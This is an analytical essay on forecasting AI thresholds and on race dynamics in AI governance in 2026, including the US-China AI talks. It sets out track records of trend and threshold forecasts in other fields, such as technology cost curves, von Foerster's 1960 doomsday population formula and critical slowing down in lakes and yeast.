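In a financial network, links can protect against small losses and spread large ones. Suppose a bank fails and costs its lenders $30 million, and each lender can survive a loss of $5 million. If the bank borrowed equally from three lenders, each loses $10 million and all three fail. If it borrowed equally from ten, each loses $3 million and all survive. But if the total loss is $60 million, each of the ten loses $6 million and all ten fail. With three lenders, only three would fail at first. The more connected network is safer up to a loss of $50 million and more dangerous beyond it. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi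 proved a general version of this result in 2015.

AI companies depend on many of the same chip makers, data centres and investors, so one large failure could leave several companies with less money for training compute at the same time. Bank regulators can estimate such risks because banks report what they owe one another, but contracts between AI companies and their suppliers are mostly private, so outsiders can't calculate how large a loss the industry could absorb.

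### Promises made and changed in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The pledge had applied regardless of what rivals did, so Anthropic could have lost its position by keeping it, without slowing anyone else. By September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling on the whole industry to slow down.

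A company that won't slow down alone but would slow down alongside its rivals behaves like a firm in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model. This is weak evidence for the model, because nobody had estimated the cutoffs beforehand. The summer's incidents could also explain Amodei's call.

The White House accord of 29 September commits the six companies that signed it to less. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes a one-page document in which they agree to internal controls, a team to check those controls, outside evaluation and board oversight. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Kumari's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor or testing method.

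The accord sets no limit on speed, so it barely changes the formula's prize or penalty for racing. Outside evaluators could in principle reveal secret progress, but their job under the accord is to check whether a company's controls work. Fudenberg and Koh's mechanism requires rivals to learn how capable the company's unreleased models are.

Talks between the United States and China have already lapsed once. The two governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year their presidents affirmed that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that the Geneva channel didn't survive the change of American government, mainly because of who had staffed it. Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that more than two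 years then passed without an official dialogue. Neither side had cheated or faced a larger temptation to cheat, so the formula doesn't describe this kind of breakdown.

In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to new talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, who said both countries would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. In November, Trump announced that he and Xi Jinping had also agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of them. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump,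 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Trump and Xi both seem to rely on their personal relationship. Trump told Xi they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but he has two years left in office, so both sides know roughly when an agreement that depends on him could end. At the 2026 pace of about four summits a year, they would meet about eight more times before he leaves office.

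The incident channel has a better chance of lasting than a limit on AI development would. A country loses little by warning a rival about an accident and may prevent a crisis, so it has little reason to break the agreement. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will still depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Countries would be much more tempted to break a limit on development. Chris McGuire, a former US national security official whom VOA also quotes, said China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up.

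UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* reports that the two governments also plan to compare how they test advanced models before release. That could make secret progress easier to detect, but only if they share results as well as methods.

### What anyone could measure

To date a breakdown, a forecaster would need to know the quantities in these models and how they are changing.

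| Quantity | Can anyone measure it? |
|---|---|
| Delay before rivals learn of internal progress | Yes, if companies let outsiders see and date their unreleased models |
| Gap in capability between companies | Roughly, for released models |
| Links between AI agents and their strength | Yes, by a developer that controls the agents |
| Prize for breaking an agreement | Partly, from revenue; the value of a decisive lead is a guess |
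| Weight a company gives to the future (δ) | No; its investments and stated forecasts offer only hints |
| Speed of safety research compared with AI development | No, because the two have no common unit |
| Yearly risk of disaster | No; current figures are guesses |

The last of these matters most in the race model and is the hardest to estimate. In the example, a difference of four percentage points in yearly risk determined whether firms could hold back, and experts' estimates of the danger from AI differ by far more than that.

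### The claim that AI will emerge from relationships

Some contributors to AI safety forums claim that advanced AI will emerge from relationships between people and AI systems, not from more compute. They say this will happen through "relational" phase transitions and has already begun. They cite AI systems that seem to keep a stable identity across conversations and to behave consistently without anyone rewarding them for it.

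The best case for this idea starts with experiments on conventions and conformity among language models, in which groups behaved in ways that testing their members individually wouldn't reveal. People and AI systems also influence one another, so a company that tests one model at a time could miss a change spread across millions of conversations. Shutting down one system wouldn't reverse the change, and benchmark scores might rise smoothly while it happened.

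This is a good reason to study groups of people and AI systems, but it doesn't establish that a phase transition is coming. The forum writers call what emerges "coherence", which could mean consistent answers, lasting memories or shared goals. Each would need its own measurement, and the writers propose neither a unit nor a critical value. The behaviour they describe also has ordinary explanations. A chatbot can keep up a personality because it has a record of earlier conversations or because its users keep responding to it. The group experiments don't show that scale is irrelevant either, since the critical share of committed agents differed between models.

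The claim is also hard to refute as it stands, because its supporters say the change is quiet and may not look the way people expect. A testable version would name an ability and predict how much interaction produces it. Researchers could have people work with small, medium and large models for 10, 100 and 1,000 sessions, then test each pair on new problems. For comparison, they could pair strangers with fresh copies of the models that have been given written notes from the same sessions. A sudden improvement at the predicted number of sessions, in models of every size but not in the comparison groups, would support the claim. If performance depended on model size and hardly changed with the number of sessions, the claim would be wrong.

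## How trend and threshold forecasts have done outside AI

Most threshold claims about AI are too new to check, but forecasters in other fields have been extending trends and predicting sudden changes for decades. Their track record gives a rough idea of how far to trust either kind of forecast and what goes wrong first.

### Fifty-three technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested trend extrapolation on historical data. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to milk and beer, and kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement. For each technology, they started from past dates, fitted a trend to the previous six years of data and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

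In the simplest version of their model, the logarithm of the cost, *y*, changes each year according to

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + μ + *n*(*t*)

where μ is the average yearly change and *n* is a random shock. Someone who draws an ordinary trend line expects costs to return to the line after a bad year. In this model they don't. If a shortage makes a product 10% dearer this year, next year's improvement starts from the higher price, so shocks pile up and forecasts get worse with distance even if the forecaster knows μ exactly.

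Usually the forecaster doesn't know μ exactly, because it has to come from a limited number of past changes, *m*. The average squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, measured in units of the squared size of a typical yearly shock, is then

(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (τ + τ²/*m*)

The τ term comes from accumulated shocks, and the τ²/*m* term comes from error in the estimated rate. The second term is larger when the forecast horizon is longer than the period the data cover. A forecaster who relies only on the faster pace of AI since 2024 has between two and three years of data, so in forecasts for about 2029 and beyond, most of the uncertainty would come from error in the estimated rate.

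The table gives the square root of the formula, which is the typical error.

| Years ahead | Typical error, in yearly shocks, from 5 past changes | From 16 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 |

The real squared errors were about twice as large as this, so the typical error was about 1.4 times the figure in the table. The simple model doesn't account for the tendency of good and bad years to come in runs. When Farmer and Lafond added one number for how strongly a shock carries over to the next year, the model matched the growth of the errors over the whole 20 years. They chose that number to fit the errors, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, although the same number had to fit the errors however far ahead the forecast looked.

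They also found that the fastest-improving technologies were the hardest to forecast. The yearly shock was roughly three-quarters as large as the yearly improvement. For a technology whose cost halves every 1.4 years, about as fast as the transistor's did, a ten-year forecast based on 16 past changes would typically be wrong by a factor of about 11, or nearly five years' worth of progress. Anyone using a similar trend to date an AI milestone ten years away should probably expect an error at least that large, even before accounting for doubt about where the milestone lies on the curve.

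A forecast can be useful even with a large error. From 33 years of data on solar modules, Farmer and Lafond concluded that prices would most likely keep falling by about 10% a year, with a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be above the 2013 price of 82 cents a watt. Their formula gives a median of 15 cents for 2030 and a 95% interval from 2 cents to $1.13. Expert opinion has sometimes done worse. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three.

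These results may make the method look slightly more accurate than it is. The study excluded 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, but it identified them using the whole record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Progress also tended to be slower than forecast at the longest horizons, though few series were long enough to test this well.

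Forecasting costs from a more plausible cause than the passage of time doesn't seem to help much. Wright's law, an alternative to the simple time trend, holds that costs fall as the total amount ever produced grows. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two methods and finds that their errors have the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases.

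### Jumps of a century or more

Farmer and Lafond's data contain several breaks where a trend changed, but these were too small and too rare to ruin the forecasts. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, set out to find such breaks. It measures a jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units and had been rising by two units a year, and five years later somebody reaches 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the new record came 95 years early.

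*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 38 trends and found a jump equal to at least ten years of progress in 20 of them and at least a hundred years in 15. Some of the trends were too irregular to predict the next point. Excluding these left 12 of the 38 trends (32%) with a clear jump of at least a hundred years. Ten events accounted for these jumps.

The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of sending a message across the ocean about 2,000 years ahead of its trend, and nuclear weapons put the energy released per weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead. But the energy an army could buy per dollar did not clearly jump, so anyone tracking cost would have seen a much smaller change than someone tracking weight.

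The size of a jump also depends on which curve the earlier trend is assumed to follow. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship size had been growing exponentially. It was only 11 or 13 years ahead if growth had been hyperbolic, which means it eventually gets steeper than any exponential.

The researchers describe the 32% as a loose upper bound. They looked for inventions that seemed abrupt and asked other people for suggestions, so the figure should not be read as the chance that an ordinary technology will jump. Nobody knows how much more likely they were to pick a trend with a large jump than one without, but if they were ten times as likely, a true rate of only 4.5% would produce the 32% they found.

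On average, each trend had one large, clear jump per thousand years, or a 1% chance in any decade. But some of the series include long ancient stretches with hardly any data, which lowers the average. Of new data points, 1.4% were large, clear jumps.

Very little of this is evidence for thresholds. A telegraph cable is faster than a ship because it works differently, not because a feedback loop passed a critical value. Some jumps are more relevant because they came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. After a single flight in 1956, airspeed records went from rising by 16 miles an hour each year to rising by 129. The survey found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress in its AI trends, including the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018 and image recognition when AlexNet won its competition in 2012. For image recognition, though, the researchers had only two earlier years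 of results to compare AlexNet with.

### Infinity on a Friday

The best-known threshold forecast with an exact date appeared in *Science* in November 1960. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot calculated that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The article caused a sensation in newspapers and magazines around the world, according to MacEachern's *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026). The forecast was partly a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday (Nautilus, *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity*, 2026), but the curve behind it was a serious fit to real data.

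Fruit flies in a bottle multiply more slowly as they get crowded. Von Foerster's team argued that people might do the reverse, because they can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population would be better at overcoming whatever limits its growth. If the growth rate rises in proportion to the population, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population going back to the time of Christ and got

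*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. The curve missed the estimates by about 7% on average, and they gave the date a margin of five and a half years. Napoleon, they wrote, could have predicted it within 30 years from the population figures of his own time.

The table compares the formula with rounded figures based on United Nations estimates.

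| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Yearly growth by the formula | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% | about 2% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion | 2.1% | about 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% | about 1.3% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion | 14% | about 1% |

For more than thirty years, the formula seemed to underestimate world population. The systems scientist Umpleby lists the follow-ups in *Science*, including a 1975 article on whether doomsday was on target and his own 1987 article, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms noted in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. Nautilus quotes the economist Javier Birchenall, who found that the formula had consistently been more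 accurate than conventional population projections, which were too low throughout the 1960s and 1970s.

By then the forecast had already failed, and the growth rate showed it. The formula needs growth to keep speeding up, but the growth rate peaked in the 1960s, too late for anyone to have seen it in 1960. By 1980 the rate was below the formula's, although the population was further ahead of the formula than in 1960. A demographer who tracked how strongly population size fed back into growth would have noticed the problem about fifteen years before one who only counted people. The Slovenian report *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026* says the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told *Popular Science* that von Foerster's picture was right at the very moment it stopped being right.

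Falling birth rates, not a shortage of food or space, stopped the growth. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, credits von Foerster with correctly expecting that human ingenuity would keep most people fed. For most of history, better farming had meant that more children survived and had children of their own. But in the 20th century, people who became richer and better educated, and who could get contraception, chose to have fewer. Women had more than five children on average in the early 1960s and now have about 2.2. The world's population was around 8.3 billion in October 2026.

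This is an awkward precedent for any forecast that relies on a feedback loop. The curve fitted almost two thousand years of data well, the mechanism was plausible, and out-of-sample predictions stayed accurate for a generation. Then one link in the loop failed, for reasons unrelated to the physical limits under debate. The margin of five and a half years reflected only how well the curve fitted the past, and did not account for the possibility that the curve was the wrong one.

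### Later dates for runaway growth

Other researchers kept the idea that people produce ideas and ideas support more people, and tried to fix what had gone wrong. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer built a model in which technology advances faster when more people are there to invent things. He gave no doomsday date, because his model allows for parents having fewer children once they are rich enough. He also found a test that doesn't depend on fitting a curve. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated Eurasia and Africa, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from one another. By 1500, the places that had started with the largest populations had the most advanced technology. There are only a handful of such places, and they differed in more than population, but the pattern is what his model implies.

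In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson modelled the history of world output as a series of exponential stages, rather than a single accelerating curve. The stages were hunting, farming and industry, each growing about a hundred times as fast as the one before. He wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new stage would begin within a century, with the economy doubling in days. This forecast is based on only two earlier transitions, and it is too imprecise to identify the decade in which the new stage would begin.

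In 2001 Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted curves that reach infinity at a finite date to population, economic output and stock-market indices, and concluded that all of them pointed to 2052, give or take ten years. They took this to mean an abrupt change of regime around then, since none of those quantities can become infinite. In 2020 David Roodman, working for Open Philanthropy, added random shocks to a model of this type and fitted it to 12,000 years of world output. His median date for output becoming infinite was 2047. He didn't treat it as a literal forecast either, and recent growth has been slower than his model predicts.

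Part of the problem is that most of the rise in these curves happens just before the end, so data from long before are little help in dating it. *End of the world in 2026?*, a physics blog post, shows that a curve with doomsday around 2100 and an exponent of 1.17 instead of 0.99 also fits von Foerster's own data reasonably well. Birchenall adds that someone in 200 BCE who extended the growth of the farming era would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

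Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, objected in 2020 that population figures for the ancient world are mostly guesses. Without reliable figures, he argued, we can't tell whether growth was one long acceleration or a few separate bursts with different causes, such as farming and industry. One long acceleration would imply that the explosion is overdue and that a broken link in the feedback loop needs repairing, whereas separate bursts would show only that growth can change abruptly, not when it will next do so.

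In an essay that the SSC Podcast (2019) released as a recording, Scott Alexander suggested that the feedback loop between wealth and population broke around 1960, when wealth stopped producing more people, and that AI could restore it by letting wealth produce more researchers directly. This is the argument behind self-sustaining acceleration, and it makes the old growth curves more relevant. But those curves can't supply a date, because the restored loop would run at the speed of chips and software instead of the speed of human reproduction.

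### Slower recovery as a warning

A forecaster who can't measure the critical value might still notice a system approaching it. If somebody slowly flattens a bowl with a ball at the bottom, the ball's average position stays the same, but the ball takes longer to roll back after each knock. Ecologists call this critical slowing down, and in 2009 Marten Scheffer and colleagues described in *Nature* how it could serve as an early warning for lakes, climates, financial markets and epileptic seizures.

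In the simplest model, *x* is the distance from the usual state, and each step leaves a fraction *a* of that distance and adds a new random shock:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *a* × *x*(*t*) + shock

If *a* is close to 0, the system recovers almost at once. As the system approaches the threshold, *a* rises towards 1, and old shocks still affect it when new ones arrive. The variance of *x* is 1/(1 − *a*²) times the variance of the shocks.

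| Fraction left after each step, *a* | Steps until half a disturbance has faded | Variance, compared with that of the shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

An observer can therefore look for bigger swings and for a stronger resemblance between each measurement and the last. The second sign is a useful check on the first. If *a* stays at 0.5 but the shocks double in size, the variance rises fourfold, from 1.3 to 5.3, about the same as if *a* had risen to 0.9. Someone who watched only the variance would wrongly conclude that the system had become less stable.

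Warning signs have appeared in experiments where researchers controlled the conditions. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues slowly added largemouth bass to a lake in Michigan until its food web changed, and left a neighbouring lake alone. The signs appeared more than a year before the change was complete. In 2012 Lei Dai and colleagues diluted yeast colonies daily. As the dilution neared the point at which the colonies collapsed, their numbers swung more widely and recovered more slowly.

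Physicists had done something similar, with more precision, seventy years earlier. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built the first nuclear reactor layer by layer and measured the neutrons as it grew. Below the critical size, every chain reaction dies out, but the chains get longer as the pile grows, as outbreaks do when *R* approaches 1. From measurements on the lower layers, the team worked out that the pile would become critical at about the 56th layer. They added a 57th, and the reactor ran. This threshold forecast succeeded because the team knew the mechanism and could measure how the pile was approaching the threshold at every step.

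### False alarms and missing alarms

Historical records are harder to interpret. In 2012 Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings pointed out that researchers usually test warning signs on records they chose because they ended in a collapse. They compared this to a prosecutor who argues that the evidence would be unlikely if the accused were innocent, without asking how the accused came to be in court. In their simulations, conditions never changed and no threshold was getting closer, but a few populations collapsed anyway after a series of random shocks. Warning signs appeared far more often in those populations than in the full set, because a run of shocks in the same direction looks very much like slow recovery.

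Their objection weakens the many studies of past collapses, but not the lake and yeast experiments, in which researchers decided in advance to push the system past its threshold. It would also apply to AI forecasters if they searched pre-2024 data for warning signs because they already knew that the pace changed in 2024.

Tests on ordinary data have been discouraging. In 2023, Duncan O'Brien and colleagues examined plankton records from lakes around the world. They found few true critical transitions, and most of the indicators predicted abrupt change no better than chance. Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues found that stock prices became more variable before market crashes but didn't recover more slowly, which suggests that the crashes weren't critical transitions.

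Some transitions give no warning even in theory. A large enough shock can push even a stable system into a different state. Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen found neither of the usual warning signs before Greenland's sudden warmings during the last ice age, and concluded that random shocks had probably caused them. A system can also change too quickly for anyone to collect the necessary data. And when the relevant state is hidden, as people's private views are in Kuran's account of revolutions, there may be nothing to measure until people start to speak openly.

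Turning a warning into a date is harder still. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used warning signs in sea-surface temperatures to estimate that the Atlantic's main system of currents would collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95% range from 2025 to 2095. A year later Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues repeated the calculation with other temperature datasets and other reasonable choices, and got dates from 2050 to 8065. The temperature records cover about 150 years, far longer than any data series in AI.

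### Whether any AI series would do

The method needs many evenly spaced measurements of the same quantity, taken in the same way, in a system that keeps returning to its usual state. The main AI series meet almost none of these conditions. Time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index rise steeply, so the analyst must first subtract a fitted trend, and what remains depends on the curve chosen. Models come out at irregular intervals and from different companies. METR has also changed its tasks, which shifted its estimate of GPT-5's horizon by more than half even though the model was the same.

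There are also too few points to detect a change in *a*. Suppose *a* rises from 0.5 in the first half of a 20-model record to 0.9 in the second. The difference would be only about 1.3 times its standard error, too small to distinguish from chance. A hundred points in each half would make it clear, but at the present rate of releases even a hundred record-setting models would take decades to accumulate, and by then the question would presumably be settled.

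In principle, the feedback in AI research should give this kind of warning. A lead that a laboratory gained by luck would fade more slowly as the feedback approached its critical value. Detecting this would require frequent internal measurements of many small leads, and a company with those measurements could estimate the feedback directly and would hardly need the warning.

Public attention to AI offers better data than the Census survey of business use. Researchers can count news stories or searches about AI every day and measure how long each burst takes to fade. If bursts of similar size lasted longer and longer, that would be some evidence that attention was getting closer to sustaining itself. Overlapping events would make the pattern harder to interpret, and so would growth in the number of people who follow the subject. The Census survey has only about two dozen readings with the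 same wording, and the share it measures has been climbing rather than fluctuating around a level.

Groups of AI agents are the only case where someone could run the test properly. A developer can start the same group hundreds of times, change a few agents' choices, and time how long the rest take to return to their old convention. If recovery slowed as the developer added agents or made them more inclined to conform, that would be a reason to stop adding agents before the group tipped. The developer would also have records of the groups that never tipped, which Boettiger and Hastings found missing from the historical cases.
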